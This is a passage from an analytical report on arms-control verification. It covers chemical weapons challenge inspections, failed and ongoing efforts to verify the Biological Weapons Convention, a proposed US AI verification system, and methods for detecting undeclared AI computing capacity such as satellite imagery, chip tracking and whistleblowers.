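Limiting the chemical analysis stops inspectors from learning what the aircraft's coating is made of, but it can also hide a weapon that the treaty does not list. The treaty's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, so a restricted test before then could have missed them.

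The host may refuse to uncover the aircraft. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way, for example by letting them wipe the hangar floor and test the dust for nerve agent. The treaty forbids hosts to use these protections to conceal a violation, but inspectors cannot remove a cover themselves. They can only record the refusal, which counts against the host because it had many ways to protect its legitimate secrets.

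Britain tested these methods at its own government sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told Tucker's workshop that inspectors could have some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings. He also said that when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led. The trials are good evidence that an honest state can admit inspectors without giving away its secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a dishonest one, because the hosts were not hiding chemical weapons. Most trials in Britain and elsewhere also used teams of only about ten people.

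### Who can stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote against it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), which is not yet in force, has the opposite default, and an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its own Executive Council vote for it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
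|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the requesting state | Helps the accused state |
| Evidence the request may use | All appropriate information | The treaty's monitoring network and lawful national technical means |
| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some of the costs | Paying for preparations, or temporarily losing the right to request inspections or sit on the Council |

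Suppose that on each Council about 40 per cent of the members support a request, 30 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent abstain. The chemical inspection goes ahead, because only about 12 members object and it would take 31 to stop it. The nuclear inspection fails with about 20 votes in favour. Neither the accused nor the accuser may vote on either Council, but the required numbers stay the same. Any member's absence therefore has the same effect as a vote for a chemical inspection or against a nuclear one.

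The difference affects deterrence because a violator may hope that friendly governments will protect it by blocking an inspection. If inspectors would find a violation half the time but the Council approves only 60 per cent of justified requests, the chance of exposure falls to 30 per cent. The chemical rule removes most of this protection.

Letting inspections go ahead unless enough members vote to block them also makes unfounded requests harder to stop. Russia's 2022 proposal to investigate Ukrainian laboratories would have gone ahead under a rule like the chemical treaty's, because blocking it would have taken twelve votes in the UN Security Council and only three members voted against it. Managed access limits the harm from such a request by keeping an accuser from learning much about covered equipment, but the accuser would still get publicity.

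A stricter filter on inspection requests does less harm under the test ban treaty, because a state cannot move the site of an underground explosion. Speed still matters, because radioactive gases decay and aftershocks die away. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and can work for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more. If the treaty had been in force when the United States accused China of a secret test, Washington would have needed to win 30 votes using two faint tremors and whatever other technical evidence it was willing to show. It could not have based the request on a spy's report, though the chemical treaty would allow that.

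No Council has yet voted under either rule, so these comparisons come from the texts alone. Governments might be more reluctant to offend an accused state than one would expect from the numbers, or more willing to let inspectors settle an argument.

### The record so far

Tucker found that no party had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2002, five years after the treaty took effect. None is publicly known to have requested one since. The OPCW must still be ready to carry one out, and according to OPCW (2025), a conference of the parties has asked it to improve its readiness.

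Governments have often suspected one another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. Britain invited the OPCW to take samples in England but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny under a clause in Article IX. The clause requires an answer within ten days, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

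In 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria. It worked with the Syrian government's consent. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, whereas an investigation under Article IX would have examined whether a state had used chemical weapons. The mission could confirm an attack, but it could not be used to search undeclared stores.

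On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack in Douma, near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. This would have avoided the legal objections to the airstrikes and might have produced evidence that other governments accepted, but it might also have failed. A fact-finding team reached Damascus the same day but could not enter Douma for another week because of security problems, and a challenge inspection team would have faced the same problems. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and found no violation.

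The IAEA tried to force an inspection in North Korea. After dust samples showed in 1992 that the country's plutonium declaration was false, the agency wanted to see two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, and its board saw American satellite pictures that suggested North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites.

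North Korea replied that the sites were military and had no connection to its nuclear work, and objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production and postponed the disputed inspection for years, and it never took place.

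The request therefore quickly exposed North Korea's refusal but did not get inspectors into the sites. The outcome shows that enforcing a right to inspect depends on what other states will do when the host refuses. By 1994 the United States cared more about stopping further production than about measuring past production, so it gave up early access to the waste sites to get the freeze.

### Why states do not ask

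The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some violations, though nobody can count them. Supporters can argue that this deterrence is why nobody has needed a challenge inspection. But the threat did not deter Syria, which hid bombs and rockets from the OPCW for years. Deterrence also does not explain well why governments that publicly accused others of cheating still did not request an inspection.

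Fear of finding nothing is a more convincing explanation for why governments don't request inspections. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a factory makes nerve agent, and inspectors would find proof at 40 per cent of such factories. If they find none, the government should still be 71 per cent sure. But the accused state can show the world a clean report, and the accuser may look foolish or dishonest. Inspectors are more likely to find nothing if they face a long wait at the gate.

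A government may also have to reveal how it learned of the violation. In the scenario for Tucker's workshop, the United States had a tip from a doctor who had met a chemical worker, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers, and infrared pictures of unusual activity at night. If it described the call, the managers would stop using the telephone, and if it described the worker, the local police might find him. If it withheld both, its request would rest only on the infrared pictures, which might show nothing more than a night shift.

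States with many secret sites of their own worry about retaliation if they request an inspection. Tucker lists this among the considerations that would influence any request. American law supports his point, because the act that put the convention into effect in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the treaty does not give. This puts the United States in a weak position to insist that other governments accept inspections.

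Easier alternatives to inspections on demand explain much of what happened in Syria. Fact-finding missions and consultations gave the OPCW regular contact with Syrian officials without requiring any government to make and defend a formal accusation. But they were poor substitutes for an inspection when the aim was to find out what Syria had hidden. They also explain less about Iran in the years before 2002, when Washington made public accusations but did not seek an inspection to resolve them.

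Money and staff may matter too, although a determined government could probably find both. The workshop's hypothetical inspection needed 30 inspectors, airlines could seat only ten per flight, and the cost would have forced the OPCW to cut its routine visits.

The right to demand an inspection has gone unused for so long that a first request is now harder to make. In 2002 some officials and analysts already feared that the right would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon. A government that requested an inspection now would be making an accusation no party has made in this form before, and every mistake would attract attention. The Stockholm inspections avoided this problem because states began using them within months, for a limited purpose, and visits soon became unremarkable.

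## Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention gives its parties no right to demand an inspection. Its parties have tried twice to add a verification system. The first attempt collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a nearly complete draft. The second began with a decision in 2022 and has not yet led to negotiations on a system.

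### Why biology is hard to inspect

A bacterium that divides every half hour can, with enough food, have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, which would fill roughly 280 litres at a billion cells per millilitre. A state can therefore keep a few frozen vials instead of a stockpile and grow more when it wants them. The material balance that nuclear inspectors use does not work for bacteria, because a laboratory that received a gram may legitimately have a kilogram a week later. UN inspectors could use a material balance in Iraq only because they were counting growth medium, which does not multiply.

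The equipment is small and common. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, can hold a few hundred litres and still fit in a garage. Vaccine makers, food companies and universities all buy fermenters. Workers routinely sterilise them with steam between batches, so a violator can destroy the contents within hours. Traces of DNA may survive, but they prove little if the plant had a lawful reason to handle the same germ.

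Newer methods make verification harder. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (INSS, US National Defense University, 2025) argues that a "weapon" may now be a workflow of data, design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments spread across several countries. An inspector at any one site might see nothing unlawful. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme.

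Pessimism about verification is more justified for small programmes than for large ones. A state that wants to arm its forces with germs has to dry and store them, test them in the open air, fill munitions and train soldiers. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of staff and a test island. A secret team of ten people with one fermenter would leave far less for inspectors to find, though it would pose less of a military threat.

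### Twenty-one possible measures

In September 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to examine verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports and taking satellite pictures, needed no access to a site. Others required people or instruments on site. Inspectors might interview staff, audit records, take samples or examine workers for signs of exposure or vaccination.

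For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal and whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work. They also considered its cost and its effect on research and commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some, especially in combination, could strengthen the Convention.

Combining measures helps because findings from one can be checked with another. For example, if a satellite picture shows unusually heavy ventilation at a declared vaccine plant, visitors can ask to see the machines that fill the bottles. The experts did not estimate how often any combination would catch a violator, so governments could accept their report and still disagree about whether verification was worth having.

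### The draft protocol as a working system

A special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. The group began work in January 1995 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. By early 2001 its draft was still full of square brackets marking disputed words, so in March Tóth circulated a "composite text" of about 200 pages that replaced the brackets with his own compromises. The text would have created an international organisation with inspectors and a council of member states.

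| Part of the system | What it would have done | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Made states report each year on biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites | Thresholds left out many smaller sites |
| Transparency visits | Sent up to four inspectors to randomly chosen declared sites for two days | Two weeks' notice, and the host decided what they saw |
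| Clarification | Let others question a declaration in writing, then at a meeting, then through a visit | The state could decline the visit |
| Facility investigation | Sent inspectors to a suspected laboratory or factory, declared or not | A majority of the council members voting had to approve |
| Field investigation | Examined patients, animals and the surroundings after a suspected attack or release | Natural outbreaks did not qualify |

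The transparency visits were meant to keep declarations accurate. If a state declared a vaccine plant with 200 employees and visitors found 400 people and a locked wing, they could ask the state to explain, which would start the clarification procedure. If the answers increased suspicion, another government could request a facility investigation, with up to 84 hours on site under managed access.

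This went well beyond Britain's 1969 proposal. A field investigation could cover any release of germs that raised a concern about compliance, so another government could have requested one after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, even though the victims were Soviet citizens. No state would have had a veto. Facility investigations were weaker because they would have needed a majority vote in favour, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it.

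### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. He gave several reasons.

The first objection was that the system would detect little. A party could cheat by using an undeclared site or by cleaning up a declared one in the two weeks before a visit. A rough calculation supports this objection. Suppose the parties declared 1,200 sites. The draft allowed at most 120 visits a year, so even if all were random, a given site would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit. If visitors noticed something wrong at one in five of the illicit sites they visited, the chance of detecting a given illicit site would be 2 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over five years, which would deter few governments that badly wanted a weapon.

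Supporters answered that Tóth had never meant random visits to detect violations alone. Visits would make it risky to hide a programme inside a large civilian plant, as the Soviet Union had done, and investigations would deal with undeclared sites. Supporters also expected governments to use their own intelligence to decide where to ask questions. The reply is fair, but it leaves most of the detection to intelligence agencies and to a council vote that an accused state's friends might win.

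A low chance of detecting violations would not make the system harmful, so the United States also had to argue that it would do harm. Mahley said that the draft would put biodefence at risk. A foreign visitor who learned which germs American vaccines could not stop would know which ones to use. Defenders of the draft replied that the host could refuse access to any area during a transparency visit, but each refusal made the visit less useful to the other side. American negotiators had themselves pressed for several of the limits that now made the system look weak, including the majority vote for facility investigations.

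Companies also argued that inspections could expose trade secrets. A drug firm may spend years developing a microbe that makes its product efficiently, and anyone who took a sample could grow the microbe or sequence its genes. American firms had a great deal to lose because their industry was the largest. Supporters of verification pointed out that transparency visitors would have no right to take samples, and that chemical companies had coped well with inspectors. The chemical industry's experience is reassuring about publicity and staff time but less so about samples, because a microbe, unlike a chemical, can be grown from a small sample.

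The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, while Iran, China and several other states thought the draft did too little to free trade in biological equipment. Tóth's text might therefore have failed even if the United States had accepted it. The remaining governments could have gone ahead on their own, but few wanted a system that left out the country with the most laboratories.

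On the last day of a review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference then adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces a 2022 decision that the newer group does not replace or change the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

### Practice visits and secret projects

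During the 1990s, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and other countries tested how visits would work by sending practice teams into vaccine plants, drug factories and laboratories. The teams generally reported that they could learn whether a site's layout, staff and records matched its stated purpose, and that hosts could protect commercial secrets during the visit. These results count against the claim that visits necessarily expose commercial secrets. They are much weaker evidence that visits would detect a weapons program, because the hosts had volunteered and were not making weapons.

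The inspections in Iraq tested site visits against a dishonest host. UN inspectors first visited a plant called al-Hakam in 1991, and Iraq told them that it made animal feed. The visits raised suspicion because the plant was far from other industry and had heavy fencing and bunkers, which were unusual for a feed plant. Iraq did not admit until 1995 that al-Hakam had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. By then the inspectors had the growth-medium records, and they had far wider rights than a team with two days and a host who could refuse it access.

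Further evidence appeared six weeks after the American rejection. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times described three secret American biodefence projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, using harmless material, to learn how well it spread its contents.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and grew harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax.
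- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a type of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Bacchus is the best evidence for the American claim about detection. Its builders wanted to know whether such a factory would attract attention, and their purchases raised no suspicion. The protocol might also have missed it, since a plant of that size might have fallen below the thresholds for declaration. But Bacchus tested only whether a few people could build a factory unnoticed, not whether a state could hide the stores, munitions and training that a military programme needs.

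The projects also made the American argument about biodefence look worse. The Convention bans equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes". The US government maintained that this did not cover a replica bomb built for defensive research, though its officials had disagreed on the point. Few in Washington would have accepted that explanation if Iran had been found building the same bomb. Some critics suspected that the administration rejected the protocol to keep such work hidden. The timing is consistent with this suspicion, but no public document establishes it, and the administration had other reasons, which it stated openly.

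Two weeks after the article, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the spores came from the kind of site that the protocol would have required the United States to declare. But four visitors with two weeks' notice would almost certainly have missed a few grams of powder there.

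### The Working Group created in 2022

For two decades after the rejection, the parties met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, with seven topics: cooperation in peaceful biology, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the Convention's institutions and finances. The group works by consensus, so any party can block it, and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 parties.

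The Chair's draft of October 2025 proposed that the parties set up another group, which would meet for about 20 days a year to study possible verification measures. The existing group is not drafting a verification system itself. The measures to be studied include compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, rapid investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. CBW Events reports an estimate that the new group would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget. In August 2025 delegates broadly agreed that verification should cover laboratories, production plants and collections of germs, and start with declarations, but they were less specific about what should happen after the declarations were read.

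Agreement on the text has grown quickly. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations had formally accepted about 70 per cent of it as of February 2026. By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent had at least informal agreement. This figure overstates how close the group is to success, because the remaining sentences contain the hardest disputes. Delegations can also abandon everything they have accepted if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, several would not formally confirm wording they had agreed to in informal talks.

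One dispute is over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in the new group's mandate. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that some delegations object to "possible" because they think no verification system can work without legal force. Others want to combine binding rules with voluntary ones. In August the United States, which for much of the past 25 years has been reluctant to discuss binding verification at all, raised questions about the phrase from the opposite side.

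Fluegel describes earlier American responses to calls for a binding protocol as tepid and ambiguous, so it is hard to tell whether the United States opposes binding rules altogether or only objects to promising to consider them.

Delegations also disagree about what to verify. In February the United States proposed checking only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Other governments wanted to include the ban on helping others to acquire weapons. Some also wanted to verify Article X, under which states promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries have resisted this for decades because it would let states use a system for detecting violations to complain about export controls as well.

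CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Iran has insisted on equal treatment for all seven topics, so a dispute over trade can hold up progress on verification. Russia wants the parties to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad, and in December 2025 it blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting. The United States also raised objections in August, including one to letting donors other than member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. Delegates still settled almost all of the list of subjects that future verification talks might cover.

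The group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, with the annual meeting to follow on 14–16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. A few individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, since investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its scope. Even with an agreement, work would start slowly, because the parties would not decide on the new group until their 2027 review conference. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would report to the next review conference, due in 2032.

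### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not describe the system. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. Because there was no plan to accept or refuse, Russia could praise the idea without committing to anything. Less than three months later, Russia blocked the agenda of the Convention's annual meeting.

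The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found that the White House and State Department had published no document explaining the proposal, and that the United States had submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. Officials instead held a lunchtime event, which UNODA's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised as a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech, without connecting it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

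The United States and Germany held another event in August 2026. Its description, published by UNODA, separates practical near-term uses of AI from those that must wait for more mature models and more available data. This is more realistic than the speech, and it implies that the promised system does not exist. The administration may also lack people to design one. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that a White House biosecurity team of about 30 has shrunk to a handful, though other departments also have specialists.

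Fluegel argued in December 2025 that other governments should worry less about the technical details and use the speech as a political opening. That was sensible advice at the time. By August 2026, the speech had led to two side events, but the United States had made no verification proposal in the Working Group and was questioning the words "legally-binding" there.

An AI system could still be useful without access to any site. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests building on the Convention's existing procedures and using AI to analyse data faster than human analysts can. It is less clear how much the data would reveal about a government trying to hide something.

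| Data available without a visit | What it might reveal | How a violator could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and patents | Worrying research, or experts who suddenly stop publishing | Keep publishing harmless work |
| Trade and purchase records | More equipment or growth medium than civilian users need | Use front companies, or make supplies at home |
| Satellite pictures | New bunkers, test ranges or guarded buildings | Work inside an existing drug plant |
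| Disease reports | An unusual outbreak near a laboratory | Blame contaminated meat |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Attempts to obtain dangerous genes | Make the DNA itself |

When scientists stop publishing, it can be a sign of secret weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. Software could look for similar gaps in the publication records of millions of biologists. But scientists also stop publishing when they retire, change jobs or join a company that keeps its results private.

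Because of innocent explanations like these, most of the system's alarms would probably be false. Suppose it examines 50,000 laboratories, of which 10 are illicit, and flags 90 per cent of the illicit ones and only 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9 illicit laboratories and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Real error rates would be very hard to establish, because developers would need many known examples of secret weapons programmes. Only a few are known, and most of them date from before modern biotechnology.

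A list of 500 suspects could help an intelligence agency decide where to look, but it would not persuade a government that distrusted the software's developer. Russia or China, for example, would have little reason to accept an American model's findings. They might accept an invoice or a photograph that the model had found, because they could check it themselves. Somebody would still have to visit a flagged laboratory to establish what was happening inside, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do so unless the Security Council orders an investigation.

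## Finding undeclared AI computing from outside

Large AI data centres are far easier to find than germ laboratories. The biggest draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and need rows of cooling equipment, and only a few companies can make the chips inside them. An agreement on AI could therefore rely partly on observation from outside, as the missile agreements of 1972 did. But some AI research needs only a few chips in an ordinary room, which would be about as hard to spot from outside as a fermenter in a garage.

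### What an agreement could limit

An AI model learns from data during a training run, which can use many thousands of chips for months. Governments could limit the size of training runs, the stock of chips, or the research that lets developers do more with each chip.

| Limit on | What outsiders might see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Power supply and cooling at a large data centre | What the chips inside are calculating |
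| Chips | Factory output, sales and customs records | Chips sold before anyone kept track |
| Research | Publications, hiring, scientists who stop publishing | Ideas and small experiments |

Some proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which training an AI model needs permission or is illegal. It is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. As of 2024, training the most powerful models had taken about 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. The level at which training is banned ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

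The strictest proposal is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips.

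An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If the H100s in a hidden facility averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the facility would reach each threshold in roughly the following times.

| H100s | Power needed | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
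| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, monitors could concentrate on very large sites, because a state with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to break the ban. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find a site with 1,000 chips within a month.

### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to organise the possible methods. It sorts ten of them by whose cooperation each one needs.

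| Cooperation needed | Methods | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | The state can disguise a site or make its own chips |
| Permission from the suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The state may hide equipment or records |
| Agreement from chip makers | Chips that report their location or a forbidden use | Chips already in use lack these features |

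Wasil and colleagues call the methods in the top row national technical means. Arms control treaties used that term for satellites and radars, but the top row also includes whistleblowers and bank records. The scheme is useful for planning because it separates what a government could start now from what it would have to negotiate. It does not show how small a facility each method could find, though Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of electricity use may reveal only large violations.

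### Why hidden capacity is the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten take up the question of size. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and divide the work into three problems:

- preventing escape, which means stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites;
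- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody declared.

Their main claim is that as the threshold falls, detection fails before monitoring or shutdown does. Inspectors who know where a chip is can monitor it whether it is in a group of 100 or 100,000, and if monitoring leaves too much doubt, they can have the power cut off. They can't shut down a facility they haven't found, and smaller facilities are harder to find because they leave fewer signs and resemble more of the buildings around them.

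Cooling equipment can help reveal a large AI facility, but it is less distinctive at smaller ones. A facility with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, which it typically removes with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

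Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it provides no evidence about that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

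Finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is harder than recognising one in a picture. If 3 per cent of smaller commercial buildings have cooling towers, searching a million of these buildings for towers would turn up 30,000 candidates. Analysts could rule out many of them because the towers at a data centre usually stand in tall rows on the ground, but they would need other evidence to assess the rest.

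The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that analysts may be unable to find even data centres of 50 to 100 megawatts unless they already know where to look, because the buildings can look unremarkable. Ordinary satellite photographs are much better for monitoring a known site. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after local people complained.

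Infrared images may help monitors find undeclared data centres because they show heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at 3.5-metre resolution. Electricity records are another source, since a data centre uses power steadily day and night while most offices do not. But paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also use power steadily, and monitors would need the electricity company's cooperation or stolen data to get the records. A site that generates its own power would not appear in them.

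All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not fully rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. They describe satellite pictures and electricity records as independent checks, but the two could fail together if a government plans for both, just as different sources failed together in Iraq before 1991.

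### Counting the chips

Monitors can also start from the supply of chips and try to locate them all. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to locate the facilities that held about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so the other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden.

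Epoch traced many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden facilities with 10,000 chips each. But a treaty would require owners to declare their chips, and governments could demand records that Epoch never saw, so the number unaccounted for could be much smaller.

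The calculation is a material balance, like the one for plutonium:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips declared

Even a small error in a count of chips can matter when the total is large. If monitors accounted for 99.9 per cent of 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would be missing. Those could fill two facilities of 10,000 chips, or more than 1,200 groups of 16, which is MIRI's limit. Owners would probably have thrown some of them away without keeping a record. Nobody could prove that those chips no longer existed, as with the biological agents that Iraq destroyed without witnesses.

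New chips would be easier to track. According to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-speed memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory that refused. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. If governments control all new production, they have to find the existing hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins.

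Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking would in principle work at any threshold. This seems too optimistic for very low thresholds. They admit that diverting chips gets easier when a violator needs fewer of them. A tracking system that loses one chip in a thousand is good enough to prevent a secret stock of 100,000 chips, but not one of 16.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend concentrating on chips rather than data centres. They think a government could probably hide 5,000 AI chips, because a cluster that size uses only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They add that more than 80 per cent of the electricity in data centres went to non-AI work, so a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant sites, including some that hold government secrets. Fewer than 20 factories make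 the chips, so monitors would have far fewer sites to check.

### People who know

Tracking chips and studying satellite pictures may show that something is missing or odd, but a person with inside knowledge can say where it is. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists people who would know about a secret data centre, including researchers, equipment sellers and the technicians who install its cooling. It treats interviews with them as a supplement to other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply other specialised parts. Such leads would be most useful if inspectors could then visit the suspected site.

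A simple calculation makes whistleblowers look very powerful. If 1,000 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

With 20 people it falls to 6 per cent, so large projects should be hard to keep secret and small ones fairly easy.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that estimates of exposure based on the number of staff can be badly wrong. It had roughly 60,000 staff, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, exposure that year would have been almost certain. Yet the programme expanded for about sixteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Staff members' choices were not independent, because they all lived under a government that punished disclosure and restricted travel. Many also worked on only one part of the programme or thought the United States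 was cheating too.

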